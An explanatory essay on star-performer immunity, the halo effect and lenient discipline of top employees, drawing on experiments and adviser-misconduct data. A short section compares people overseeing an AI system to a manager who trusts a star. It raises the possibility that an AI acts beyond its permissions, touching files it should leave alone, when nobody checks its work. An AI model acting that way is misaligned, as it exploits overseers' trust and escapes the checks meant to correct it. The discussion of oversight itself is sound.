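# Star-performer immunity and the halo effect in organizational oversight

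## What would it mean for a top performer to escape oversight?

Star-performer immunity is a pattern that people often claim to see in organizations: the best performers get less scrutiny than their colleagues, or milder punishment for the same misconduct. In an invented example, Ruth and Colin sell equipment to hospitals for the same company. Each takes their family to a hotel for a weekend, charges the $900 to the company card and records it as client entertainment. Colin's sales are average, but everyone at the office knows that Ruth has sold several times as much as anyone else on the team for six years. Their manager dismisses Colin but only tells Ruth to pay the money back.

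Ruth is a star performer, a person whose output is far above that of peers over a long period and is visible to others. This definition is shortened from *Stargazing* (Call, Nyberg and Thatcher, 2015), a review of research on stars from economics, sociology and management. The full version requires disproportionately high and prolonged performance, visibility and "relevant social capital". Social capital here means useful relationships, such as Ruth's with the purchasing managers of a dozen hospitals. These relationships affect how much the company would lose if she left, but a person can far outperform colleagues, and be known for it, without many of them.

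Other researchers define stars differently. In *Let's Call a Star a Star*, Kehoe, Lepak and Bentley (2018) separate job performance from status outside the organization, so a well-known person with ordinary output is one kind of star and a little-known person with exceptional output is another. In *Rethinking stardom*, O'Boyle and Götz (2025) object that studies use disparate definitions, making their findings hard to compare. They propose that anyone identifying a star should specify the type of performance, the comparison group, the length of observation and the threshold. The threshold alone can change whether stars appear to escape oversight. A manager might well overlook a padded expense claim from the one person who brings in a third of the revenue, but not from everyone in the top fifth.

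Leniency is a milder response to misconduct than one would expect from the rules or from how others are treated. Star immunity is less scrutiny or milder punishment for a star than for an average performer who does the same thing. If the manager had let both Ruth and Colin off with repayment, in a company whose rules call for dismissal, he would have been lenient to both, but there would be no star immunity. Immunity can also be partial, as it was for Ruth, who still had to give the money back.

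### Four points of oversight

The manager's decision about Ruth is only one point at which a company might go easy on her. Oversight includes at least four such points: looking for misconduct, interpreting what is found, punishing it, and rehiring the offender. Each requires a different kind of evidence.

Looking is the hardest stage to study, because an offence that nobody checks for leaves no record of being caught. Suppose Ruth, a star performer, and Colin, an ordinary one, each file 100 expense claims a year, ten of them false, and the finance department checks 50 of Colin's at random but only 10 of Ruth's. It should expect to catch five of his false claims and one of hers, even though their conduct is identical. Counts of detected offences therefore cannot show whether a company watches its stars less. That requires data on the checking itself, such as how many claims the auditors pulled,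 how far they pursued each one, and whose spending went through without approval. The comparison also has to allow for the sums at stake, since a company has good reason to audit the people who spend most.

Oversight depends on employees as well as auditors. In a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, reported by Accounting Today in 2026, a typical fraud ran for 12 months before detection, and 43% of the frauds came to light after a tip. Employees supplied more than half of the tips. If Ruth's colleagues think a complaint about her will go nowhere, they may keep it to themselves, and an audit log won't show that they did. Some stars also work where few people can observe them. In a 2016 report on harassment, the co-chairs of a task force at the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, noted that the behaviour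 of "high value" employees may go on out of sight of anyone with the authority to stop it.

Then someone has to decide how to interpret the hotel bill. The manager may think that Ruth used the wrong card by mistake but that Colin stole. In Mitchell and Wood's 1980 model of how leaders respond to an employee's poor performance, discipline depends partly on whether the leader attributes the behaviour to a cause inside the employee, such as dishonesty, or to one outside, such as a confusing form. To test for immunity at this step, a researcher would give people the same ambiguous facts, attach a brilliant sales record to half of the copies and an ordinary one to the rest, and ask what they think happened. Company files are a poor substitute because they may contain no misconduct case if the manager has put Ruth's claim down to a muddle.

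Punishment needs matched offences: the same act, the same amount, equally clear evidence, the same prior record. Without the match, Colin's dismissal proves little, because he may have had two warnings already. An experimenter can build the match in. Justice, Cohen and Hermanson (2018), in *Star Employee Occupational Fraud*, had managers read about a team leader called Chris who had charged jewellery to a company credit card. They varied the amount, $500 or $5,000, and whether Chris was a star or an average employee. The deed stayed constant across the star and average versions, so a difference in the discipline that managers expected has to come from the description of the employee. (The description covered more than talent: the star had also raised the manager's annual bonus substantially for five years.)

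Outside the laboratory, researchers have to find comparable offenders in the records. *When Harry Fired Sally* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2017) compares male and female financial advisers in the United States. After an incident of misconduct, women were 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs and 30% less likely to find new ones, although their misconduct was on average 20% less costly. A test for star immunity could use the same design to compare top producers with average ones. An extra difficulty is that a star with other offers may resign before the firm decides anything, and resignations and firings look much the same in the data.

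Studying rehiring requires career records that follow people from one employer to the next. Few industries make these records public, but financial advice in the United States does. For *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2016), the same three economists assembled the records of about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015, using a database run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator. The records contain disclosures about customer disputes, disciplinary actions and financial matters such as bankruptcy. The economists count six of FINRA's 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including settled customer disputes and final regulatory actions. They exclude complaints that the firm denied, that the customer withdrew or that are still pending. They compare advisers in the same firm, county and year, so that they don't mistake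 the effect of a strict firm or a bad local job market for an effect of misconduct.

Stars find new jobs quickly whether or not they have misbehaved, so a test for immunity should compare how much misconduct reduces the chance of finding a new job for stars and for average advisers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of stars with clean records who leave a firm find a new job within a year, compared with 80% of stars with misconduct. For average advisers, let the figures be 60% and 30%. Misconduct then lowers the rate by ten percentage points for stars and thirty for average advisers, and that difference would suggest immunity. If we compared only the advisers with misconduct, 80% against 30%, most of the gap would reflect talent. The test also needs a measure of each adviser's output, which is missing from the items Egan and colleagues list for every adviser: registrations and exams,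 jobs and disclosures.

### Misjudgement or self-interest

Even if the evidence showed immunity at one of these points, it would not explain why. One explanation is the halo effect, the tendency to let an overall impression, or one known quality, shift the judgement of unrelated qualities. Psychologists have studied it in experiments. On this explanation, Ruth's manager sincerely but mistakenly believes she is honest. Six years of superb sales have given him a high opinion of her in general, and that opinion affects how he interprets the hotel bill. If this happens in companies, leniency should shrink as the facts become harder to misread, and it should also appear among people who have nothing to gain from the star, such as an outside auditor.

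The self-interest explanation is that the manager knows Ruth cheated, or suspects it and prefers not to ask, and spares her because he benefits from keeping her. Her sales increase his bonus, and a competitor would quickly hire her. The EEOC co-chairs describe similar reasoning among employers when a "superstar" harasses colleagues, such as a high-earning trader, a law partner with lucrative clients or a renowned surgeon. These employers may be tempted to ignore the misconduct because losing the person would cost too much, and they can reason this way without any illusions about the person's character. If this explanation is right, a manager's leniency should increase with his stake in the star, and more information about what Ruth did would not change his decision.

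The two can work together, since a manager who profits from not knowing has good reason to keep his high opinion. They are also very hard to tell apart at the first point of oversight. A finance department that checks only ten of Ruth's claims because it trusts her leaves the same log as one that checks only ten because it is afraid of what it might find. But they need different remedies. Hiding the names on expense claims from reviewers would help against a halo, but would do much less against a sales director who can have the result overturned. In his case, the company would have to change who decides or what he earns by deciding.

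### Why complaint counts mislead

The number of complaints against each person is often the worst evidence on this question, though it is the most tempting to use. A star adviser with 500 clients and an average adviser with 100 might each mistreat one client in a hundred every year. If every mistreated client complains, the star draws five complaints a year and the average adviser draws one.

Complaint totals can mislead in two ways. A star with more clients can look like a worse offender than a colleague who treats each client equally badly. A firm can also appear to grant star immunity when it keeps an adviser with five complaints and dismisses another over two, though it may simply be judging advisers by complaints per client. If the first adviser has 500 clients and the second has 100, their complaint rates are 1% and 2%.

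The exposure problem is that people who do more business have more chances to misbehave and more customers who might object. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority explains in *About our complaints data* that more business can lead to more complaints. It therefore has firms report complaints per 1,000 accounts or policies in force or, for intermediaries such as financial advisers, per 1,000 products sold.

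Counting offenders instead of complaints does not remove the problem. If each client independently has a probability p of producing a misconduct record in a given year, the probability that an adviser with n clients has at least one record that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, an adviser with 100 clients has a 9.5% chance of a record, while an adviser with 500 clients has a 39% chance, about four times as high, for the same conduct. Egan and colleagues use this kind of annual measure, counting several records in one year as one. That suits their purpose of measuring how common misconduct is among advisers. Comparing stars with everyone else would also require the number of clients or, better, the number of transactions or the money involved, since a client with two million dollars in an account has more reason to complain than one with twenty thousand.

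How a firm responds to a complaint can also affect an adviser's record. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body for American brokerage and investment firms, argues in *Flawed Report Overstates Advisor Misconduct* that about 60% of customer complaints end in settlement, and that many of these settlements have nothing to do with misconduct and happen because both sides want to save time and money and be sure of an outcome. The association has an interest in defending its members, but its point is fair within limits. A firm might settle quickly to spare its best adviser a hearing, which adds an entry to the adviser's record, or pay for a vigorous defence that wins the case and keeps the record clean.

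### Why the question arises for AI

People who oversee an AI system are in a similar position to Ruth's manager. A programmer who has worked with a coding assistant for a month can see how much it gets done. He may take that good output as evidence of how it would behave on an unfamiliar task, with access to files it should leave alone, or when nobody reads its work, though he can't easily observe any of these.

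*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied a related inference, how people generalize from a language model's answer to one question to its likely answer to another. People are good at predicting a human's performance on one task from their performance on another, but poor at doing the same for a language model. The paper also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them. A strong answer to one question can lead people to trust a model on others it has not been shown to answer well.

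*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using such models in economics, gives an example of how the inference fails. One model could reliably compute (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. We would expect a person who had mastered the first calculation to manage the second. Newer models may well manage both, but the example still illustrates the habit of assuming that success at one task implies success at a similar one.

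Most of this work concerns competence, though, whereas Ruth's manager infers honesty from competence. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) is a little closer to this case, because it reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted what an AI system would choose, rather than whether it would answer correctly. They were substantially less accurate about its choices than about other people's, although misjudging a system's choices is different from excusing them.

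People can also judge a machine too harshly. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes practitioners who see strong benchmark results and expect similar gains on untested tasks, but it also cites 2015 experiments in which people turned against a forecasting algorithm after watching it perform, even when it had beaten a human forecaster. People might therefore be less forgiving of an AI system than of a star salesman.

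Self-interest matters here too, because a company that sells access to a model loses money every week the model is withdrawn, whatever its engineers believe about how it behaves. Unlike Ruth, though, the model cannot resign and take its customers to a competitor, and that threat gives her much of her hold over her manager. The exposure problem also returns on a far larger scale. A model with a hundred million users will generate more reports of bad behaviour than one with a million, even if it behaves better in any given conversation.

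## Does strong performance change how people judge a person's other qualities?

If the halo explanation is right, Ruth's manager judges her honesty by her sales. Psychologists have studied such judgements for over a century and have shown that a general impression of someone can change ratings of their particular qualities. They disagree about how much of the link between these ratings in real workplaces is error. The best-known experiments vary a person's warmth or looks rather than their performance.

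### Officers, cadets and a Belgian instructor

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), he noted that people rating industrial employees seemed to think of each employee as good or inferior in general and to rate every particular quality accordingly. He found the same pattern in the army, where superiors rated officers on physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character, despite emphatic instructions to judge each quality independently.

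*Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, repeats Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with his scores for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. (A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores show no tendency to rise together, and 1 means they follow each other exactly.) For three other raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Eight judges also rated cadets on general ability as officers and on flying, a highly specialized skill, and the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.67. Thorndike thought such correlations "too high and too even" to be accurate.

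Thorndike's correlations are suspicious, but we can't tell from them which quality influenced the ratings of the others. *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* describes his officers as judging almost solely by physical appearance. But physique and character would also be correlated if respect for a man's character had raised his score for physique.

An experiment can settle the direction of influence. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed each of 118 University of Michigan students one of two seven-minute filmed interviews with the same psychology instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a pronounced accent. He was warm and welcomed discussion in one interview, but in the other he was cold and set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. The students rated how much they would like him as a teacher, then rated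 his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

Nisbett and Wilson showed students a film of a teacher acting either warm or cold. On an eight-point scale, average liking was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, and a large majority of the cold group disliked it. Another 34 students watched the films without sound, and their ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between versions, so the gap did not arise simply because he smiled more in the warm one. The silent films could not be used to test the accent ratings, though, and he may have spoken more harshly when he played the cold teacher.

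The students did not notice the influence. Most of a group of 34 said that their liking for the man had not affected their ratings of his attributes. Nisbett and Wilson asked another 56 the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold version got cause and effect backwards, reporting that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. One young woman protested: "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance." So if a halo effect shapes how Ruth's manager sees her, asking him will probably not reveal it. Nisbett and Wilson drew a similar lesson for rules on blind review and conflicts of interest, advising suspicion even of virtuous, disinterested people who insist that they can judge independently.

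They took their results as evidence for a strong form of the halo effect, which alters judgements even of things people can see for themselves. A weaker form would be enough to mislead a supervisor. The manager can't see Ruth's honesty the way the students could see a face, so he only has to presume good things about someone he admires, or read an ambiguous fact kindly, to explain her hotel bill as a mix-up with a card.

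Much of the later research examines physical attractiveness. Kordsmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Halo effect of faces and bodies*, cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that covered 76 samples and about 8,200 people. Attractiveness correlated at 0.28 with other favourable judgements, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in them. In their own study, 123 German and 100 Japanese observers judged photographs and body scans of 165 German men, and both groups showed strong attractiveness halos. *What is beautiful is still good* notes that many earlier studies were small and used few faces, with limited diversity. The effect appears real and widespread, but modest on average.

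### What a correlation between ratings can show

A simple model shows how a halo could produce Thorndike's pattern:

rating = true trait + h × general impression + noise

Here h is how strongly the general impression affects each rating. Suppose two traits, such as honesty and technical knowledge, are unrelated in reality and each has a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely people differ). Suppose the general impression also has a variance of 1 and is independent of both traits. If h is 0.7 and each rating has its own noise with a variance of 0.5, then each rating has a variance of 1 + 0.49 + 0.5 = 1.99. The two ratings would be uncorrelated without the halo, but the shared impression adds h² = 0.49 to their covariance, so they correlate at 0.49/1.99, or about 0.25.

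Even with a correlation of 0.25, the effect on one person can be large. If the manager's impression of Ruth is two standard deviations above average, the halo adds 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 to her honesty rating, about one standard deviation of the ratings. Colin may be just as honest, but if the manager's impression of him is average, the halo adds nothing to his rating. In this model, people who make the best impression gain the most.

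Nobody can tell from the ratings alone how much of their correlation comes from halo. Suppose there is no halo, and honest people really do tend to know more about the products, with a true correlation of 0.37. With the same noise, the ratings would correlate at 0.37/1.5, which is again about 0.25. Researchers call the real relationship between qualities "true halo", an awkward term because the relationship is not an error, and they call the part that raters add "illusory halo". Cooper discussed this distinction in the 1981 review *Ubiquitous Halo*.

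Some evidence suggests that good qualities at work go together. In *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000) reviewed research on core task performance, helping beyond formal duties, and avoiding harmful behaviour such as theft or absenteeism. Employees who scored well on one of these tended to score well on the others. Viswesvaran and Ones infer that a general factor underlies all three, and they argue that halo effects in individual raters' judgments cannot fully explain it. Campbell, whose 1990 model divides performance into eight dimensions, thought the true correlations were small enough that employees would rank differently on each dimension. One of his dimensions is personal discipline, which includes not breaking rules. If Campbell is right, a manager can infer little about a salesperson's expense claims from her sales.

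Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, tried to separate real overlap from error in 90 years of studies. They compared ratings by the same person with ratings by different people. If one supervisor rates both Ruth's honesty and her knowledge, his halo can affect both scores, but a halo peculiar to him cannot link the scores if someone else rates her knowledge. They found that halo inflated the correlations between dimensions by 33% in supervisors' ratings and by 63% in colleagues' ratings. A true correlation of 0.50 would therefore appear as about 0.67 in a supervisor's ratings and 0.82 in a colleague's. Even after they removed halo and three other sources of error, a general factor accounted for 60% of the variance.

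However, this method may understate the halo effect for star performers. Everyone at Ruth's company knows her sales record. If two supervisors both overrate her honesty because of it, their independent ratings will agree, and the analysis will treat that agreement as a sign of accuracy. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a critical review, notes more generally that high agreement between raters may reflect a bias they share.

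In a laboratory, researchers can control how strongly qualities are correlated. Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotapes with widely different correlations between qualities. These differences had only a small effect on the correlations in people's ratings, and raters overestimated the true correlation only when it was weak.

Several studies even found "negative halo", in which ratings correlate less than the qualities themselves. An ordinary positive halo can produce this result if the ratings are also inaccurate. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, which reanalysed data from two of the studies, supports this explanation over the idea that raters overcorrected. If the true correlation in the model above is 0.6 and everything else stays the same, the ratings correlate at (0.6 + 0.49)/1.99, or about 0.55. The halo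 is as strong as before, but noise lowers the correlation by more than the halo raises it.

Because of problems like these, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, proposed a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, had already pointed out that researchers had no agreed definition of halo. These problems don't undermine Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, which used the same instructor in both films and did not depend on a guess about how traits go together. But they limit what we can learn from a company's appraisal forms. If its top salespeople also get the highest scores for integrity, managers may be overrating them, or the salespeople may be more honest than average.

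Researchers can sometimes check ratings against the facts. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of medical school interviews, describes work by Talamas and colleagues in which people who looked at photographs of university students expected the attractive ones to do better academically. Attractiveness did not correlate with the students' actual academic performance. A similar check on ratings of employees' honesty would be an audit that treats every employee alike.

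### From good results to good character

An experiment that Barry Staw published in 1975 comes closer to Ruth's case than studies of warmth or good looks do, because it varied what people believed about performance. Staw had small groups estimate a company's future sales and earnings from its financial data. He then told some groups that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their real results. The groups told they had done well described themselves as more cohesive and better motivated than the others did, even though all of them were describing teamwork they had just taken part in. The experiment is still an imperfect match for Ruth's case, because cohesion is different from honesty and the participants were judging themselves as well as each other.

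Reputation can also affect how people judge someone whose work they have not yet seen. *The Power of One Word to Paint a Halo or a Horn* reports an experiment in which people at a national medical education conference watched a video of a trainee after receiving a favourable or unfavourable "handover", one teacher's briefing to the next about a learner. Their evaluations demonstrated a halo effect. The design did not ensure that the groups were alike to begin with, so the experiment is weaker evidence than a fully randomized trial. Such briefings are also familiar in companies, where a new finance director may hear that Ruth is brilliant before he sees any of her claims.

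The business academic Phil Rosenzweig applied the idea to whole companies in a 2007 book, also called *The Halo Effect*. He argues that when profits rise, observers credit a company with good leadership and a healthy culture, and when profits fall, they find fault with the same leaders and culture. For example, journalists admired how Cisco, the maker of networking equipment, handled customers and acquisitions while its share price soared in the late 1990s, and criticized both after the price collapsed. Rosenzweig's cases are less conclusive than an experiment, since a company may really have changed in the meantime. But they are a reason to distrust studies that ask people to rate the management of firms whose profits they already know.

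Outcome bias, a related error, is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person could have known when making it. In experiments Baron and Hershey published in 1988, participants read about choices such as a doctor's decision to perform a risky heart operation. They had the same information as the doctor, but they rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when the patient died. Many also said that the outcome should not count.

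Gino, Moore and Bazerman extended this to ethics in *No Harm, No Foul* (2008). Participants condemned the same questionable conduct, such as a drug researcher's misuse of trial data, more severely when it led to harm. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct, which she denies, in some of her other papers, so this result needs support from independent teams.

We need the broader halo effect, in which success makes a manager think better of Ruth as a person, to explain why he would excuse her false claim because of her sales record. Outcome bias would help her if her family weekend had led to a contract, because he might then treat the claim as a lucky investment. But her sales were to other customers, on other days, and did not result from the claim.

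Such an impression does not always soften judgements of wrongdoing, as *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* concludes. In *Order in the Court* (2018), McDonnell and King found that courts hearing employment discrimination suits were less likely to find prestigious firms liable, but punished them more severely when they did. A good reputation may therefore protect someone while the facts are in doubt but count against them once the facts are clear. These effects occur at the second and third of the four points of oversight, interpreting and punishing, so a study that measured only one could easily mislead readers about the other.

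### Can training or better forms reduce the halo?

Warning people about the halo effect may not prevent it, which would suggest that careless thinking isn't the only cause. *The Halo Effect Revisited: Forewarned Is Not Forearmed*, a 1981 follow-up to Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, states this conclusion in its subtitle. Decades earlier, *Procedures in employment psychology* had similarly advised that the average rater would not overcome the bias unless the rating scale helped him do so.

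A behaviourally anchored scale ties each score to a description of behaviour. A manager rating Ruth's integrity, for example, decides whether she "submits every receipt within a week" or "often needs a reminder", rather than just picking a number out of five. This should reduce the influence of a general impression, but it does not eliminate it. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of such scales in ten nursing homes. Independent raters agreed with one another to a significant degree, but their scores clustered at the generous end and showed halo effects. The paper also cites evidence that the order of the criteria on a form influences the halo effect.

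Training can reduce the measured halo without improving the judgements. Bernardin and Pence reported in 1980 that raters trained to avoid halo and leniency showed less of both but were also less accurate. In the model, this could happen if a trainer tells managers to spread their scores out and they comply by varying them more or less arbitrarily. If the noise variance rises from 0.5 to 2, the correlation between unrelated traits falls from 0.25 to 0.49/3.49, or about 0.14. The measured halo shrinks by almost half, but h is still 0.7, so Ruth's reputation adds as much to her honesty score as it did before.

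In frame-of-reference training, trainers give raters a shared standard for each quality, have them practise on examples and correct their scores. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis found it the most effective kind of training for improving accuracy. However, it depends on good examples of the behaviour in question, and a manager who never sees how Ruth fills in her claims has nothing to apply the standard to.

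Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, give little reason to expect that a company could identify halo-prone managers and keep them away from appraisals. They measured how consistent a rater's halo errors were from one occasion to another, on a scale where 1 would mean perfectly consistent. When both the people rated and their behaviour changed, the figure was only 0.18. The errors were moderately stable only when raters saw the same people in the same recorded episodes, so a manager who shows a strong halo effect when rating one employee may show none when rating another.

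*Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* cites the argument of Murphy and colleagues that controlling the halo effect can sometimes do more harm than good, because an overall evaluation may be a valid guide to a specific one. This is a fair point about annual appraisals, where managers have to estimate qualities they have only glimpsed. It applies much less to expense claims, which the company can check directly, for example by calling the hotel.

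### From a kinder rating to a lighter audit

A halo can change how people rate someone, but none of these studies measured whether it also leads them to check that person's work less. A manager who overrates Ruth's honesty has a reason to audit her less often, but whether he does also depends on how much money is at stake and who chooses which claims to check.

Suppose checking a claim costs $40 and recovers the full sum if the claim is false. The manager thinks one in ten of Colin's $900 claims is false, so he expects to recover $90 per check and checks them. Because of a halo effect, he thinks only one in fifty of Ruth's claims is false. He expects to recover $18 from checking a $900 claim of hers, so he lets it through. But if she claims $5,000, he expects to recover $100, so checking makes sense even with his high opinion of her. His opinion would not affect which claims were checked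 if a computer picked them at random.

Researchers could test this directly by giving auditors a limited number of checks to divide among employees who had filed identical claims but had different sales records. Auditors who believed that sales records were unrelated to honesty would have no reason to check the stars less. The researchers could also vary whether the auditors gained anything from the stars' sales, to see whether a halo alone was enough to reduce checking. Experiments on discipline, such as the one by Justice and colleagues, can't answer this question because the manager already knows about the jewellery.

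## Do managers punish a top performer less for the same offence?

Most experiments on how managers respond to misconduct concern salespeople, and they usually find that managers go easier on the better of two performers who commit the same offence. However, many of these experiments compare a top seller with a poor one rather than an average one. When Justice and colleagues compared a star with an average employee, managers expected others to favour the star but said they would not do so themselves. Studies of rank, which is easy to confuse with performance, often find that high-ranking people are treated more harshly.

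### Top sellers and poor sellers

In 1989, Bellizzi and Hite published an early experiment on how sales managers respond to unethical selling. In a 1992 study of 246 sales managers, DeConinck varied the salesperson's performance and the consequences of the act, and found that performance affected some of the kinds of discipline the managers chose. DeConinck and Thistlethwaite, in *Sales Managers Perceptions Of The Appropriate Response To Unethical Sales Force Behavior*, also found harsher discipline for poor performers. Oddly, the managers in that study were harsher when the consequences were not severe, which is a reason to be careful about relying on any one of these studies.

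Bellizzi and Hasty (2003), in *Supervising Unethical Sales Force Behavior*, tested ways to make managers treat top and poor sellers alike. Managers still went easier on the top seller when a company policy stated that the behaviour was unacceptable, and when the salesperson had a pattern of similar behaviour. In separate follow-up experiments, the researchers added a training programme about judging ethical matters by the severity of the act and a policy that prescribed a level of punishment, but neither closed the gap.

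The most surprising of these results is that prescribing a punishment did not ensure equal treatment. Suppose a company's rules say that misleading a customer costs a seller one month's commission. If every manager followed the rule, top and poor sellers would lose the same amount, so some managers in the experiment must have departed from the prescribed punishment. They were answering a questionnaire, so nobody could overrule them, whereas a personnel department in a real company might refuse to approve a lighter penalty. The experiment therefore suggests that writing a rule down is not enough, but it does not show whether enforcing the rule would work.

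Managers can also be lenient for reasons unrelated to performance. Ong and Lim propose in *Who Avoids Punishment?* (2026) that leaders with discretion reduce punishments because they care about their subordinates' wellbeing. Ruth and Colin could both benefit from that, so taking away a manager's discretion might make punishments harsher for everyone but leave much of the gap between a star and an average employee.

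One limit of the sales experiments as evidence of star immunity is that they compare top sellers with poor ones. Suppose managers would give both a top seller and an average seller a punishment of 60 out of 100, and a poor seller 75. An experiment that compared the top seller with the poor one would find a gap of 15 points, even though the top seller got no better treatment than an average colleague. The managers might already have wanted to get rid of the poor seller and used the offence as their chance.

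The research is also limited in the kind of offence it covers. As Justice and colleagues point out, the salespeople typically broke the rules to make a sale, for example by misleading a customer about demand to get a higher price. This benefited the company and perhaps the manager. Ruth's false hotel claim took money from the company, so a manager who would forgive a misleading sales pitch might not forgive her.

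### A star who steals from the company

Justice and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing a star with an average employee and by writing a story in which a team leader, Chris, charges personal jewellery to a company card. They recruited 119 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and accepted only people in the United States with a degree and at least a year of management experience. Each participant imagined being Chris's manager at a specialty printing company and read one of four versions of the case.

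The participants then predicted how most managers they had worked with would respond, from 0 ("do nothing") to 100 ("terminate Chris"). They also predicted how likely those managers would be to tolerate the violation, again from 0 to 100. The average predictions were:

| Chris's performance | Amount charged | Expected discipline | Expected tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $500 | 73.38 | 20.88 |
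| Star | $500 | 62.00 | 38.50 |
| Average | $5,000 | 84.38 | 18.58 |
| Star | $5,000 | 75.61 | 24.94 |

Across thefts of $500 and $5,000, expected discipline averaged 69.15 for the star and 78.15 for the average employee. Expected tolerance averaged 31.37 for the star and 19.88 for the average employee. Both differences were statistically significant. Participants expected about the same discipline for a star who took $5,000 as for an average employee who took $500.

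Even so, the nine-point gap in discipline is small by the usual standards, at about 0.4 of a standard deviation. If the predictions roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prediction about the star would be milder than a randomly chosen one about the average employee about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if performance made no difference. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 17 points. Participants expected fairly severe discipline even for the star, so the immunity they predicted was only partial.

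The researchers had expected the star's advantage to shrink as the theft grew, because at some point keeping even a very valuable employee isn't worth the risk to the manager. The advantage in tolerance fell from 17.6 points at $500 to 6.4 at $5,000, and the advantage in discipline fell from 11.4 points to 8.8. Neither change was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to estimate them precisely. With four equal groups, the estimated difference between two gaps has twice the standard error of the average gap. The 2.6-point drop in discipline has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the star's advantage might almost disappear for a large theft, or it might grow.

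### What managers say about themselves

The participants said what they would do themselves before predicting what other managers would do. In their own answers, they punished the larger theft more severely, but Chris's performance made no statistically significant difference to how severely they punished him.

Justice and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to social desirability bias, the tendency of respondents to report the conduct that looks best instead of what they would do. Participants claimed to be stricter and less tolerant than most managers when Chris was a star, but their answers about themselves and others did not differ significantly when Chris was average. Bellizzi and Bristol found in 2005 that sales managers also claimed to be stricter than their peers. After allowing for this bias, Bellizzi and Bristol still found milder discipline for top sellers.

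If this explanation is right, the predictions about others are the more honest answers. A manager who would be ashamed to admit protecting his best employee can safely say that other managers do it. This would also explain why there was no discrepancy when Chris was average, since a manager gains little by sparing an average employee and so has less to hide.

But the participants may have been honest about themselves and too cynical about everyone else. Someone who believes that bosses protect their stars will predict leniency from "most managers" in the star version and not in the other, which would produce the same pattern. The experiment would then have measured managers' reputation and would be weak evidence of what they do. The order of the questions may also have contributed. Participants had just reported their own response and what influenced it, and Justice and colleagues acknowledge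 that this could have affected their answers about others.

People can also be sincerely wrong about what they would do. It is easy to say you would dismiss an employee your annual bonus depends on when both the employee and the bonus are imaginary.

Justice and colleagues tried to correct the answers statistically. They gave each participant a bias score, the difference between the answer about themselves and the answer about most managers, and included it in the analysis. Chris's performance then had a marginally significant effect on discipline but still none on tolerance. This correction cannot show which explanation is right, because it relies on the assumption that the answer about other managers is closer to the truth. For example, if a participant puts his own discipline at 80 and that of most managers at 65, his bias score is 15, and subtracting it from 80 just gives his prediction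 about other managers. The statistical model may subtract less than 15 points, but any correction toward 65 relies on the same assumption.

About half the participants said they had seen one category of employee receive a milder punishment than others for the same violation, so they may have been remembering real cases when they predicted what most managers would do. But the favoured category could have been senior staff or the boss's friends rather than star performers. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that managers *believe* star immunity is common, but weaker evidence that it is. A better test would be to give participants real authority over someone whose output affected their own pay, and observe what they did when that person cheated.

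### Letting a star off can help the next offender

In a second experiment, Justice and colleagues asked what happens after a company has spared a star. A different group of 108 managers imagined supervising warehouses for a maker of remote-control planes. In the scenario, a star warehouse manager had once charged a personal vehicle repair to the company, and the chief executive had told the participants either to discipline the star or not to. Terry, an average warehouse manager, had now done the same.

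Participants gave Terry an average of 73.18 on the 100-point scale when the chief executive had ordered discipline for the star, and 47.81 when the chief executive had let the star off. This 25-point difference is nearly three times the difference between the star and the average employee in the first experiment. The scores reflect what participants said they would do themselves, and the researchers found no sign on this question that people were presenting themselves as stricter than their peers.

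The results for tolerance are less secure. Participants were more willing to tolerate Terry's act when the star had gone unpunished (44.51 versus 24.05). But this time, those who had read that the chief executive punished the star showed evidence of social desirability bias, and the effect was not significant when participants made predictions about most managers.

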